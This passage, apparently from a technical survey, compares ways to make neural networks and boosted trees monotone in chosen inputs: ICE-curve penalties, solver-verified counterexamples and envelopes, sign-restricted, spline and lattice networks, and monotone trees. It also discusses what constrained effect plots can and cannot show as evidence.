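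Choosing the best of five weights makes these results look better than they are. If the penalty had no effect and errors varied only by chance, the best of five penalised networks would beat one ordinary network five times out of six, or in about 17 of 20 combinations. The errors did vary a lot. For the simplest network and one of the commuting inputs, the error was 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 at a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 at 0.4. The tables also give only prediction errors, so they don't show whether the penalty made the networks more monotone.

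### Searching for counterexamples

A solver can check all the values between grid points at once. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network can be written as linear equations with if-then conditions. The solver looks for two cases that differ only in the constrained input, where the case with the higher value gets the lower prediction. It either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

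Sivaraman and colleagues use the solver to correct each prediction as the model makes it. For an input that should raise the prediction, the corrected model is the upper envelope

$$f^{\text{up}}(x_S, x_C) = \max_{z \le x_S} f(z, x_C),$$

where $z$ runs over all allowed values up to the person's own. This is the highest point that the person's ICE curve has reached so far. Raising $x_S$ only adds more values to choose from, so the maximum cannot fall. In the house price example, the envelope raises the prediction at 6.75 rooms from 19 to 24. A lower envelope, which takes the minimum over all higher values, would instead reduce the prediction at 6.25 rooms from 24 to 19.

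The solver searches every value for each new person, so the guarantee covers values between grid points and people outside the training data. It also doesn't depend on a penalty weight. If several inputs have constraints, the solver has to search them jointly, because combining separate envelopes can produce a function that is not monotone.

In the experiments, the original networks had counterexamples for up to 98 percent of the records. Correcting them hardly changed the accuracy. For fuel consumption, the mean squared error was 9.33 before correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after, depending on which inputs were constrained. The correction took a few seconds per prediction, and longer for larger networks. Finding the worst counterexample anywhere in the network took 48 minutes.

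The envelope can spread an extrapolation error, though. If the network has no data for districts with three rooms per house and predicts far too high a price there, the upper envelope raises every prediction above three rooms to at least that price. Similarly, if the network predicts far too low a price at the high end of the range, the lower envelope reduces every prediction for fewer rooms to at most that price.

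Sivaraman and colleagues also added counterexamples to the training data, with outcomes based on the network's own predictions. On average, this removed 62 percent of the counterexamples on test records, so a guarantee still required the envelope. With both the added data and the envelope, the error on Boston house prices was 11.07 when crime was the constrained input, compared with 14.37 for the ordinary network. The results come from three random splits of the data and vary by about 3 between splits.

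*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* turns a penalty into a guarantee by raising its weight until a solver verifies that the network is monotone. Each check during training can be slow, but new predictions take no extra time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying that small changes to the inputs cannot change a network's decision. Checking is even harder for networks of smooth S-shaped units, so existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear models or may miss violations.

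### Models that cannot violate the requirement

The oldest way to build a monotone network is to restrict the signs of its weights. If no weight is negative and every unit's output rises with its input, raising an input to the network cannot lower the network's output. But common units such as ReLU are convex, and combining rising convex units with non-negative weights always gives a convex function. As *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out, the network then cannot fit non-convex shapes, such as the strength of concrete, which rises more and more slowly with age.

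In Tan's experiments, a monotone network with S-shaped units recovered a logarithmic curve with a typical error of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ReLU units, the error was 0.244 and the recovered curve was almost a straight line. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes newer designs that avoid this problem, for instance by combining several kinds of unit.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, build a network from flexible curves called splines. A spline rises if each coefficient is larger than the one before, so they define each coefficient as the previous one plus $e^{\omega}$, where $\omega$ is an adjustable number. Since $e^{\omega}$ is always positive, the curve rises whatever value $\omega$ takes during training.

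Their comparison on standard datasets suggests that the choice between such methods makes little difference to accuracy:

| Correct predictions on test records | Reoffending | Loan default | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty raised until a solver confirms monotonicity | 68.8% | 65.2% | – |
| Counterexample training with an envelope | – | – | 86% |
| Sign-restricted weights with mixed units | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% |
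| Monotone splines | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% |

Lattice networks use a table of adjustable values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. Narayan and Zhao, in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, give a formula for two inputs scaled between 0 and 1, which we can rearrange as

$$l(x_1, x_2) = (1-x_2)\big[\theta_1 + x_1(\theta_3-\theta_1)\big] + x_2\big[\theta_2 + x_1(\theta_4-\theta_2)\big].$$

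The slope in $x_1$ is $(1-x_2)(\theta_3-\theta_1) + x_2(\theta_4-\theta_2)$, a weighted average of two differences. If training keeps $\theta_3$ above $\theta_1$ and $\theta_4$ above $\theta_2$, every ICE curve for $x_1$ rises, whatever the value of $x_2$. A lattice with $d$ inputs needs at least $2^d$ corner values, or about a million for 20 inputs, so Narayan and Zhao recommend combining many small lattices when there are many inputs.

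Boosted trees guarantee monotonicity by rejecting any split that would give the higher values of an input a lower prediction. They also limit the predictions of later leaves so that further splits cannot reverse the order. Each tree is then monotone, so their sum is too.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance, using three software packages on five credit datasets. Averaged over the packages, the loss in AUC ranged from 0.1 percent for peer-to-peer loans (829,347 training records) to 2.4 percent for Polish companies (7,352 records). For the Polish companies, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose by 12.9 percent. Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 inputs there, more than in any other dataset, so some of the constraints may have been wrong.

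### Smoothness and target curves

Most of these methods deal only with monotonicity, whereas a penalty on ICE curves can encourage any shape that an analyst can express as a formula:

| Method | Guarantees monotonicity | Smoothness | Target curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on ICE curves | No | Encourages it | Encourages it |
| Slope penalty at real records | No | No | Can match its slope at those records |
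| *DIM* | No | No | No |
| Monotone envelope | Yes | No, adds flat stretches and corners | No |
| Sign-restricted or spline network | Yes | Possible with an added penalty | Possible with an added penalty, if the target is monotone |
| Lattice | Yes | Possible with an added penalty | Can fix its shape exactly |
| Monotone boosted trees | Yes | No, predictions move in jumps | No |

An analyst can combine a guarantee with a penalty. ICEnet's smoothness penalty needs only a network with adjustable weights, so it would also work on a network that is monotone by construction. The network's design would then prevent falling curves, and the penalty would make rough curves less likely without ruling them out.

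The entry for lattices follows from their formula. Before the interpolation, the software usually passes each input through an adjustable function $c_1(x_1)$. In a single lattice with two grid points per input, each person's ICE curve is then

$$a_i + b_i\,c_1(x_1), \qquad b_i \ge 0,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the person's other inputs. If an expert fixes $c_1$ to a rising target curve, everyone's curve has exactly that shape, but the size of the effect can still differ between people. Narayan and Zhao describe a penalty on the third differences of $c_1$, the same measure of roughness that ICEnet uses. In this simple lattice, smoothing that one function smooths every person's curve. But the formula also prevents two people's curves from having different shapes, which may help explain why Gupta and colleagues found similar patterns for everyone in their larger lattice network.

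### The plot as evidence

A sensible ICE plot is some evidence that a model has learned a sensible relationship if the model wasn't trained to have a particular curve, because the plot could have looked wrong. Suppose that 95 percent of models that learned the right relationship have a rising curve, and 30 percent of those that didn't also have one. If the two kinds are equally common, seeing a rising curve increases the probability that the model is right from 50 percent to $0.95/(0.95 + 0.30) = 76$ percent. If training forces every model to have a rising curve, seeing one leaves the probability at 50 percent.

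The expert's knowledge may still be a good reason to trust the curve, but the plot provides no further reason. Effect plots in general can look acceptable even when the model's behaviour is not. If a model was trained with a penalty, curves for new people at values between the grid points can still show whether training enforced the requirement, but not whether the requirement was true.

The curves of unconstrained inputs can still provide independent evidence about whether a constraint is correct. Suppose two inputs are nearly equal in every record and the outcome equals either of them. A linear model then predicts well if its two slopes add up to 1. If a false rule forces the first slope to be −1, the second has to be +2 for the model to keep predicting well. An expert who expected a slope of at most 1 for the second input would have reason to question the rule for the first.

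Prediction error on held-out records is another check, and the false monotonicity rule in the ICEnet simulation showed up in it. It is less useful for finding violations. In Tan's simulations, the monotone network and the ordinary networks had AUCs within 0.004 of each other, although the ordinary networks had violations in about 40 percent of the tests.

Models with similar AUCs on the original test data can perform differently when conditions change. In one setting, Tan's monotone network had an AUC of 0.854 and the two ordinary networks had 0.853 and 0.852. When Tan multiplied all the test values by eight, the monotone network's AUC fell to 0.815 and the others' fell to 0.800 and 0.736. The true risk in this simulation rises with exposure, so the test favoured the network built to follow that pattern.

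With real data, an analyst needs outcomes from the new conditions, such as a later period, to judge whether a constraint is reasonable. Koklev trained the peer-to-peer lending models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The constraints lowered the AUC on the later loans by at most about 0.1 percent, which is better evidence that they were reasonable than any plot of the constrained curves.
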